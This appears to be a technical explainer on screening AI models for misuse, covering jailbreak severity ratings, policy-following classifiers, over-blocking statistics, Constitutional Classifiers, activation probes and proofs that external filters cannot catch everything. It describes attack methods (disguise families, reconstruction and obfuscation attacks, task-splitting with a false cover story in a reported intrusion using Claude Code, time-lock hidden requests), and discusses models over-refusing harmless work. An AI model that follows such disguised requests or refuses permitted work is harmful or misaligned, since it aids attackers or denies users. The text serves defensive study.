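Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for example when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Given Anthropic's account of it, Amazon's bypass presumably belongs at CJS-0.

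A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what existing tools can already do, so it changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

This rule makes sense for one attacker with one tool, but it is harder to apply when many companies offer models. FAR.AI's results suggest that somebody whom Claude Fable 5 refuses could jailbreak a less protected model instead. If reviewers count that model's help as already available, one company's weak safeguards lower the official severity of jailbreaks on every other company's models. If they don't, they may call a jailbreak severe when it adds little to what attackers can already get. The draft compares a jailbreak with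 publicly deployed resources, a phrase that allows either reading.

By November the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which overlap closely with Anthropic's criteria.

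Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. The central comparison would be harder to make for biological weapons, because testers can run two exploits to see whether both work but cannot safely test two sets of instructions for a pathogen. They would have to rely on expert judgement.

### Whether skill can be bought

FAR.AI's random search required no judgement about which attack to try next. If a program can run such a search for a few hundred dollars, it might seem that a novice needs only money to match an expert.

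For known techniques and weakly defended models, that is close to true. Serpa and colleagues' agent, for instance, extracted secrets from dozens of models without supervision. Open models can also do work that closed models often refuse, which is why Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write their forbidden requests and open models to rate them.

AI attackers have been better at prompt injection than at exploiting software, however. When researchers had leading models from early 2025 attack AI systems, the models succeeded in 49% of prompt injection attempts on average, but even the best model succeeded in under 26% of attempts to exploit the surrounding software. Newer models are much better at hacking, but it still makes sense that prompt injection would be easier for them, because language models were built to write persuasive text.

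Attacking the best-defended services takes more skill. The one-bit attack ran automatically, but people had to invent it first. FAR.AI's prices apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit, and the group withheld details of the jailbreaks that worked. A novice can buy this skill only after somebody has built it into a tool, although a capable programming model may soon be able to build one.

Buying a jailbreak also doesn't give the attacker knowledge of the subject. Earlier research found that jailbroken models often gave worse answers, which would leave a novice with instructions he could neither trust nor check. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which jailbreaking stopped making answers worse as models became more capable. If that holds, the model supplies the subject knowledge too, and the novice's ignorance protects the public less than it used to.

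There is less evidence from actual crime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) opens with a cybercriminal of limited technical skill who turned to AI in early 2025. This single case shows that this can happen, but not how often it does or how much the AI contributed. The paper proposes breaking such claims into quantities to measure and track, and works through phishing as an example. For a screen, the useful quantity would be how long a jailbreak takes to spread from the experts who find it to people who could not have found it themselves.

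## Catching direct harmful requests

A user needs no jailbreak or special tools to ask the travel assistant how to alter a passport. Because the user states the request plainly, the classifier only has to decide whether the provider's policy forbids it.

Harmful requests about altering passports are easy to identify, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to alter one. Identifying harmful requests is much harder when burglars and locksmiths ask the same question, or when hackers and the people who defend against them do. Mistakes with direct requests therefore come mainly from where the policy draws its line and how well the classifier applies it.

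### How a classifier gets its policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples is not given the policy behind the labels. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and engineers have to retrain it whenever the company changes a rule.

For *Llama Guard* (2023), Meta trained a language model on its own list of risk categories. There were six at first, and a later version used 13 hazards from MLCommons, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Because Llama Guard was a language model, it could also adapt somewhat to other policies from examples in its prompt. Without such examples, it did about as well as OpenAI's own service on OpenAI's moderation test, and with them it did better.

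Gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes the policy as an input each time it judges a text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The operator of a gaming forum can therefore write a rule against discussing cheats and enforce it without training a model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies for teenage users, written as prompts for the same model.

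OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons about a policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the text it flags to the reasoning model.

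Newer models are designed to reduce the delay. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a classifier with a fast mode for standard categories and a reasoning mode for unusual policies. *Jev-Guard* (2026) searches a tree of policies for the ones that apply, then checks the text against only those. The two steps together take 240 milliseconds on average.

A model given a policy may not apply it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three versions of a policy. The model had to list exactly which rules the conversation broke. The simplest version had about 16 independent rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed the rules in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

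| Share of conversations with every broken rule identified | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This measure is harsh because the average conversation broke about six rules, and a model that found five got no credit. A screen often only has to detect whether any rule forbids the request. The fall from the first column to the second is more worrying. On the second version, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected it. The model seems to handle single rules fairly well but to do poorly at working out how they combine.

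Perfect screening is impossible for some policies. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on a particular word meets that condition, but a ban on code that would ever delete someone's files does not, because no algorithm can determine in general what a program will eventually do. Classifiers in use fall well short of this limit, but the proof is still a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises perfect screening for any policy.

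### When an operator may permit what the provider forbids

Suppose the provider forbids instructions for altering passports, but a company that trains border officers wants an exception so that its trainees can learn how forgers work. A trainee's question may match the travel customer's word for word, and a classifier that receives only the question can't classify both correctly.

Several screens now accept a different policy for each caller. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify its own forbidden categories and threshold, and *SingGuard* (2026) has a default policy that an operator can narrow, expand or replace. Whoever controls these settings decides what the screen blocks. The provider can let any operator add restrictions, because making a travel assistant stricter, for example, endangers nobody. But it should grant permissions based only on its records of verified accounts,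 not on claims in the prompt.

In the SafePyramid results, exceptions caused most of the errors on the second version for most models. Zhang and colleagues found that models often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception and missed context that ruled it out. An attacker could easily supply such a phrase. It is probably safer for ordinary code to look up the account and choose between two complete policies, one with the permission and one without, so the classifier never has to decide whether the exception applies. *Jev-Guard* leaves a similar choice to a model, which picked the right branch of its policy tree 93.1% of the time. The same accuracy on permissions would mean about one mistake in 14 decisions.

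The classifier still has to follow whichever policy it receives. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model partly on examples where changing the policy changes the verdict on the same behaviour. The model judged 89.3% of cases correctly on the team's own test but only 71.8% on DynaBench, a test from another team. An operator with a newly written policy should probably expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

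### Requests with legitimate and harmful uses

Defenders test computer systems by attacking them, so many cybersecurity requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. After Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
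|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems); writing exploits; finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
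| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited class includes techniques that Anthropic acknowledges defenders regularly use, such as evading security software. Anthropic blocks them even when an honest defender asks, because they help attackers much more than defenders. A prompt can't establish who is doing the work or with what authorisation, and Anthropic says that legitimacy in the high-risk class depends on both.

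The rule on software flaws also depends on facts outside the prompt. Fable 5 could look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for flaws that only it could find. The correct verdict on the same prompt can therefore change when another company releases a better model. A classifier can only approximate this rule, presumably by judging how hard the flaw would be to find.

These classifiers do not cover fraud, game cheating or automated captcha solving, although separate classifiers cover some of these. The term "cyber safeguards" therefore does not include protection against scams.

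### The cost of blocking too much

Anthropic deliberately set the cyber classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. To soften the effect, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged prompts instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average.

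Users vary widely around that average. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student might have run into the safeguards every day while a novelist never noticed them. Rerouting protects the public only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help with the same request, so a provider has to check this again whenever it makes a stronger model the fallback.

Users can't easily tell an answer weakened by a safeguard from an ordinary bad one unless the provider tells them. Anthropic at first hid its safeguard on requests about developing frontier language models, then reversed the decision within days of the launch. In a statement that Willison linked to on 11 June, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called its choice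 to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

In biology, as in cybersecurity, legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that capable attackers exploit this overlap to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Anthropic accepted many false alarms at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

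In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. After the change, most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology reached Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

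Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and research-level requests. But the 85% figure measures only the drop in how often the system reroutes people, and a classifier that missed more attacks would also reroute people less often. An operator comparing two versions of a classifier also needs their detection rates.

A company can also reduce false alarms by changing what it forbids. With Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic began to allow searching for software flaws, while still rerouting penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, and attributes part of the improvement to this change. The new policy permits some requests that the classifier was right to block under the old one. It may well be a better policy, but this part of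 the improvement isn't evidence that the classifier got better at telling requests apart.

### What one prompt does not show

Even a classifier that applies its policy perfectly can't distinguish between two people who send the same words. Someone who asks how burglars get into houses may want to protect their own home or rob someone else's. If the classifier receives only the question, the provider has to decide whether answering it does more good than harm across everyone who asks.

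People disagree about such decisions. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, asked 95 people whether a model should answer seven everyday questions that could hide a bad purpose. About 57% favoured answering a question about how scammers obtain personal information, and 15% favoured refusing. When the question was how someone had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 13% favoured answering and 66% favoured refusing. The largest group, 42%, was neutral or unsure about a question on how hackers had broken into a website in the news.

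The survey is small and does not settle what a policy should say, but it suggests that some complaints about over-blocking are disagreements about the policy, which a more accurate classifier would not resolve. Xu and colleagues also note that a model can give partial help instead of refusing. For example, it can explain how scams work in enough detail for someone to recognise one, while leaving out the information needed to run one.

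Judging one prompt at a time also fails when an attacker splits a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. In the best-known case, a 2025 operation against about 30 targets, the attackers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, small tasks that resembled defensive security work. In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reported that the group broke into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points.

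The attackers also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, a false story that made the operation partly a jailbreak. But splitting the operation into separate tasks would have been a problem for a screen even without the story, because security staff also inspect networks, test passwords and sort through data. Any single task could lack signs that its results would be used in the next stage of an attack.

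Anthropic's 2026 list would forbid much of this work regardless of what the user said about his employer. Such broad rules make it harder to evade screening by splitting a task into smaller requests, because more of those requests are themselves forbidden. They also block the real penetration testers whom the attackers were imitating.

### History and verified access

A screen that reads the whole conversation can catch a harmful project split across several messages, though an attacker may get around this by starting a new conversation for each part. The screen can also clear innocent requests that look alarming on their own, such as a question about poison after an hour of work on a crime novel. But an attacker can fake this work, so the provider should let context raise suspicion more readily than remove it.

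The provider then needs the account's history, which can show that questions asked weeks apart are parts of one project. But a toxicologist's history will also contain many questions about poisons, and an attacker who splits the questions among several unlinked accounts may leave nothing suspicious in any of them.

With verified access, the provider checks directly who is using the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. There are two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets safeguards designed for professional research, but the restrictions on hacking stay in place. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, had just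 enrolled the first life scientists.

Verifying users is the most convincing answer to dual-use requests because it supplies information that the text lacks. It suits hospitals and established security firms better than students or independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. Verification establishes who someone is, but not what they will do with the answers. A verified employee can turn to crime or lose their password to a criminal, so the provider still has to monitor these accounts, arguably more closely than others.

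### Tests of over-blocking

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured over-blocking by pairing each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. Experts wrote 500 pairs on weapons, political violence and crime. One harmful prompt asks for a famous 1950 robbery updated with modern security systems, while its harmless counterpart asks only for an account of the robbery. The test produces two scores from 0 to 100, one for risky answers to the harmful prompts and one for refusals of the harmless ones, with lower scores being better.

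| | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Ranking the models by either column alone would be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless prompt, but gave the riskiest answers. O1 refused harmless prompts about a quarter as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a moderately higher risk score, so models differ in how much usefulness they give up for safety.

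All four models are old, and the harmful half of the test consists of disguised prompts, so it is a poor measure of how models handle direct requests. The harmless half is more relevant but fairly easy. Its prompts are about history or general education, which hardly any policy forbids. A screen could allow all of them and still block every request a virologist makes for work. To detect this, an operator has to test the screen on real requests from the professionals it serves, labelled under its own policy.

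Testing with plain harmful requests can reveal gaps in coverage. FAR.AI's tests at Google, for example, found little blocking in advance outside biology. Even if a system has an excellent screen for one topic, it may have none for another, leaving only the model's own refusals to stop harmful requests there.

The share of real misuse that arrives undisguised is harder to establish. Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers sessions in which a safeguard fired, whether or not the user meant harm or hid their purpose. Even a careful count of confirmed misuse would probably overstate the share of undisguised requests, because disguised ones are more likely to escape detection.

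### What the attacker needs to know

Someone who makes a direct request needs to know almost nothing about the service. They type a question, and if the policy doesn't cover it, they get an answer. A threat model for direct requests should therefore assume that anyone with an account can make them, and should describe in most detail what the policy forbids and who has permission.

Publishing the policy gives little help to someone making a direct harmful request, since he could find out whether the policy forbids it by asking. It helps a security firm more, because the firm can check whether the screen will block its work before it builds a product. A determined attacker can use the policy to plan a disguise or to choose harmless-looking parts for a larger task, but he is then no longer making a direct request.

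## Catching jailbreaks

Suppose the customer who wants to alter a passport hides his question inside a long story. A classifier can look for the forbidden aim, in this case altering a passport, despite the story around it. It can also look for signs of disguise, such as an elaborate role for the model to play, encoded text, or an instruction to ignore the rules. Both approaches miss some attacks and flag some honest people.

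### Looking for the aim and looking for the disguise

A simple test for disguised requests is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Some automatically generated jailbreaks contain strings that no person would write, so a filter can block them for high perplexity. But *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that many jailbreaks keep the harmful aim while changing the wording and structure, which makes surface signs unreliable. For example, a perplexity filter would miss a jailbreak written as a fluent story about a forger, because the text has normal perplexity.

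Classifiers that look for a prompt's harmful aim can fail to find it when the request is wrapped in a story. Several of the harmful prompts that the classifier *GLiGuard* (2026) missed had the request inside elaborate fiction or a role-play persona. Others looked harmless without the earlier messages, which GLiGuard doesn't receive.

New jailbreaks are much harder to catch than familiar ones. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested classifiers on harmful cybersecurity requests in plain words, the same requests with published jailbreaks applied, and versions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as new stories.

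| Share of attacks missed | Plain requests | Published jailbreaks | New stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' chosen probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The probe missed fewer of the published jailbreaks than of the plain requests, even though its training data included none of those jailbreaks. The most likely explanation is that the disguises themselves looked suspicious. The new stories hid the aim without adding anything suspicious. The researchers acknowledge that some of the labels are probably wrong, but these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points.

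Detectors that look for disguise also flag harmless prompts that share its features. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for prompts that combine text and images, flagged 6.9% of 218 harmless prompts that asked for a role or a particular style of answer. Three other detectors flagged 8.7% to 34.0%. Encoded text poses the same problem, because programmers paste it into coding assistants for ordinary reasons.

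A classifier that looks for a prompt's aim can mistake a sensitive subject for a harmful request. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that even filters built from large models flagged harmless text containing words such as "bomb", including discussions of history. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. SelfGuard did worse on sensitive wording than on role-play, flagging 18.4% of harmless prompts with sensitive wording.

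A screen should probably use both kinds of evidence but give them different weight. Signs of disguise are a good reason to examine a prompt more closely but a poor reason to block it, because novelists and programmers routinely write prompts with the same signs.

### Seven families of disguise

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts the published methods into seven families. The last column of the table is an inference about what signs of each family a screen could detect.

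| Family | How the attacker makes the prompt | What a screen might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Score-guided search | Uses scores or other internal signals to choose the next change | Often, strings that don't read like normal language |
| Small edits | Changes the order or spacing of the text | Odd formatting |
| Written by a model | Has another language model write and refine it | Often nothing on the surface |
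| Several messages | Moves towards the forbidden subject step by step | Little in any single message |
| Model weaknesses | Uses languages or formats that safety training covered badly | An unusual format, which honest users may share |
| Persuasion and framing | Presents the request as a legitimate task | A role or justification, also common in honest prompts |
| Altered templates | Makes many variants of a known jailbreak | Resemblance to the original |

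Attackers can combine families of jailbreaks, for instance by having a model write a persuasive story and then spreading it over ten messages. A screen with a separate detector for each family would therefore be easy to get around. It is more promising to train one classifier to recognise the same aim under many disguises, as Anthropic did in 2025.

### How Constitutional Classifiers learn the aim

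Sharma and colleagues began with a constitution, the written list of forbidden and permitted content described earlier. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing and using certain listed chemicals. Its permitted list is much longer and includes subjects that only sound similar, such as purifying natural gas. This classifier has to detect only one kind of harm, so the permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, which a provider would need another safeguard to stop.

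The researchers then turned the constitution into training data:

1. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category on both lists, along with answers. The researchers removed any accidental refusals.
2. Software translated and paraphrased these examples, or put them inside known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. The wording changed but the label stayed the same.
3. A model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invented new attacks.
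4. The researchers added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, to reduce false alarms.

The same request appears under many disguises with one label, so the classifier has to learn what the disguises have in common. Detection improved with more kinds of disguise, more data and larger classifiers.

At each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The server can't reverse a decision to stop the answer, so the highest score so far is what matters in use. The researchers therefore gradually shifted the training towards that score.

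A streaming classifier can stop an answer too late. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the output classifier stopped 117 answers only after they had revealed something harmful.

Both classifiers reduced the number of successful attacks. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, the attack success rate was about 14% with the model's safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many testers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

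The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they seemed innocent, and others scored points by getting very long answers. The scores therefore probably overstate how much useful help the testers got.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a leaky screen might hinder somebody making a weapon. They assumed a task of 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success if the model gives full detail and 50% if it gives half. Their best tester's results suggested that an attacker would get full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest. The chances of completing the task are

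$$0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5)^{50} = 0.77^{50} \approx 0.0002\%$$

without and with the screen. The second figure is about two in a million. The researchers call the model illustrative, and it leaves out something important: a person who notices that a step has failed can ask again. The real benefit could be far smaller, though it should still grow with the number of steps.

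### Why judging prompts and answers separately failed

Later tests at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that exploited the division of work between the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls them reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a large harmless text and has the model assemble them. The input classifier misses the question because it never appears in one place. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones. The output classifier receives only the answer, which looks harmless without the prompt that explains what the words mean.

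The input classifier's training data covered part of this, since it included prompts that set up a code. But the classifier had to detect every such prompt before the model began to answer. If it missed one, the output classifier lacked the information to correct the mistake.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt. It scores the prompt alone first, then uses the whole conversation to score the answer every few tokens as the model writes it. This helps against reconstruction because the pieces of a harmful request often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them. It also helps against obfuscation because the classifier can read the prompt that gave the harmless words their second meaning.

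The exchange classifier needed no special training, since the ordinary input classifier also worked on whole exchanges. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the answers.

### A first stage that escalates

To reduce computation, the researchers chained two classifiers, with the smaller one first. The first classifier never refuses a prompt and only escalates the ones it flags to the second, so its false alarms use some computing time but do not deny anyone an answer.

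An attack that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches the second, so the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. This gives less assurance against attacks disguised in ways unlike any in those tests.

OpenAI's fast first stage for biology checks only whether the text concerns biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts. A topic filter can ignore how a request is framed as long as the subject remains recognisable, but a code that hides the subject may defeat it. The filter also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

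### Reading the model's activations

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier at the first stage. It calculates a score at every token:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability of harm. $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, as before.

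Single tokens can produce misleadingly high scores. During training, the researchers therefore average each score with those of the tokens just before it:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad M = 16$$

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2. Alone, the high score would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all sixteen is about −1.4, which means a probability of about 20%. A harmful passage raises many scores in a row, so it also raises the average. The probe was most accurate with a window of about 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the server then has to store only one number.

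The training also has to allow for conversations that start innocently. Each conversation has a single label, so if two begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for their shared opening towards 50%. The researchers instead weighted each token's error by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless count for almost nothing, so it can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should when one alarm can end an answer.

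In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe's accuracy on long prompts depended on how many tokens it averaged over. In prompts close to a million tokens long, a linear probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99.1% of attacks because the harmless material diluted the signal. A design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that used the highest average over any ten tokens, which missed 3.0% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

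*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses 8 billion operations per token. According to Anthropic, the full system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

A probe and a separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. When the probe flags an exchange, the final system calculates

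$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and decides on that score. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence what the model writes more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but DeepMind's chosen probe missed twice as many of the new stories as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The two companies tested different models, probes and subjects, so neither result settles the question.

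### What the testers found

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack four versions of the defence. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to six or more of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two language-model stages | Final system with probe |
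|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 19 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Running cost (separate classifiers = 100) | 100 | 150 | 28 | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate was about half the old design's, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance about one time in five. The differences among the three newer systems are even less certain.

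Pooling those three systems, which all judge prompts and answers together, gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, although Anthropic also changed some of the questions, rewards and models between tests.

The exchange classifier also took testers longer to break. Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half detail, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The testers reported these hours themselves.

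Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and nobody got answers to all eight questions in even half the detail. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that the system resists people working mostly by hand, but weaker evidence that it resists automated attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language-model stages, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK AI Security Institute's one-bit attack on Constitutional Classifiers used more than three times as many queries as all the final system's testers combined.

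### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise can make the model's answers worse, because the model has to decode the question and perhaps encode its reply. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. It scored 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that split up the question and obscured the answer.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. A model that is usually wrong may be worse than no model for a novice who can't check its answers.

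A screen can therefore reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, if it forces the attacker to use a disguise that worsens the answer. Detection rates don't measure this benefit. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that others could worsen the answer even less, and a more capable model might decode them with fewer mistakes. Designers shouldn't rely on this effect without measuring it on the model they protect.

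### Why a weaker screen cannot catch everything

Reconstruction attacks work when the model can piece together a request that the screen cannot. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that under certain assumptions no amount of training can close this gap. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

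$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod" means taking the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, one squaring after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

If $n = 3 \times 11 = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, and gets 16. The maker calculates $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, then the remainder of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ divided by 20, which is 4, and gets the same answer from $2^4 = 16$. With enormous primes and a very large $t$, the maker's shortcut is still fast, while repeated squaring can take as long as the maker chooses.

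The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. The attacker encrypts a forbidden request with a key derived from the puzzle's answer. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A language model normally chooses among possible next words at random. The attacker uses those digits to make the choices, producing what looks like an ordinary harmless prompt.
3. The protected model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.
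4. The screen has too little time to solve the puzzle. Without the answer, it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

A screen that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would provide a fast way to break the puzzle, and the proof assumes there is none. The screen must therefore either let the hidden request through or block harmless prompts just as often as harmful ones.

The proof shows only that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, since it looks for hidden messages and follows them, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real thefts. This is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit a present-day assistant this way. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than the theorem, at least if "safe" allows for some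 risk.

The result extends to much more powerful screens if the model shares a secret with the attacker. This requires a model that cooperates with attackers, perhaps because somebody tampered with its training.

### When the screen reads the answer

Screening the model's answers may reveal harm that the prompt concealed. Ball and colleagues prove that this kind of screening also has a limit, but only for answers whose harm is itself very hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much easier to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out screening for them.

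An attacker might instead ask the model to encode its answer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a model that can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies. Any innocent-looking sentence could then be the encoded form of a forbidden one. A screen that reads only the answer and doesn't know the code can't tell which sentences hide forbidden content, so it would have to block everything to guarantee that none gets through.

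Even a service limited to two possible replies could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, 2,000 characters would take 16,000 queries, which batch-level monitoring might well detect. The attack also needs a model that follows the code accurately, and models in 2023 often made mistakes.

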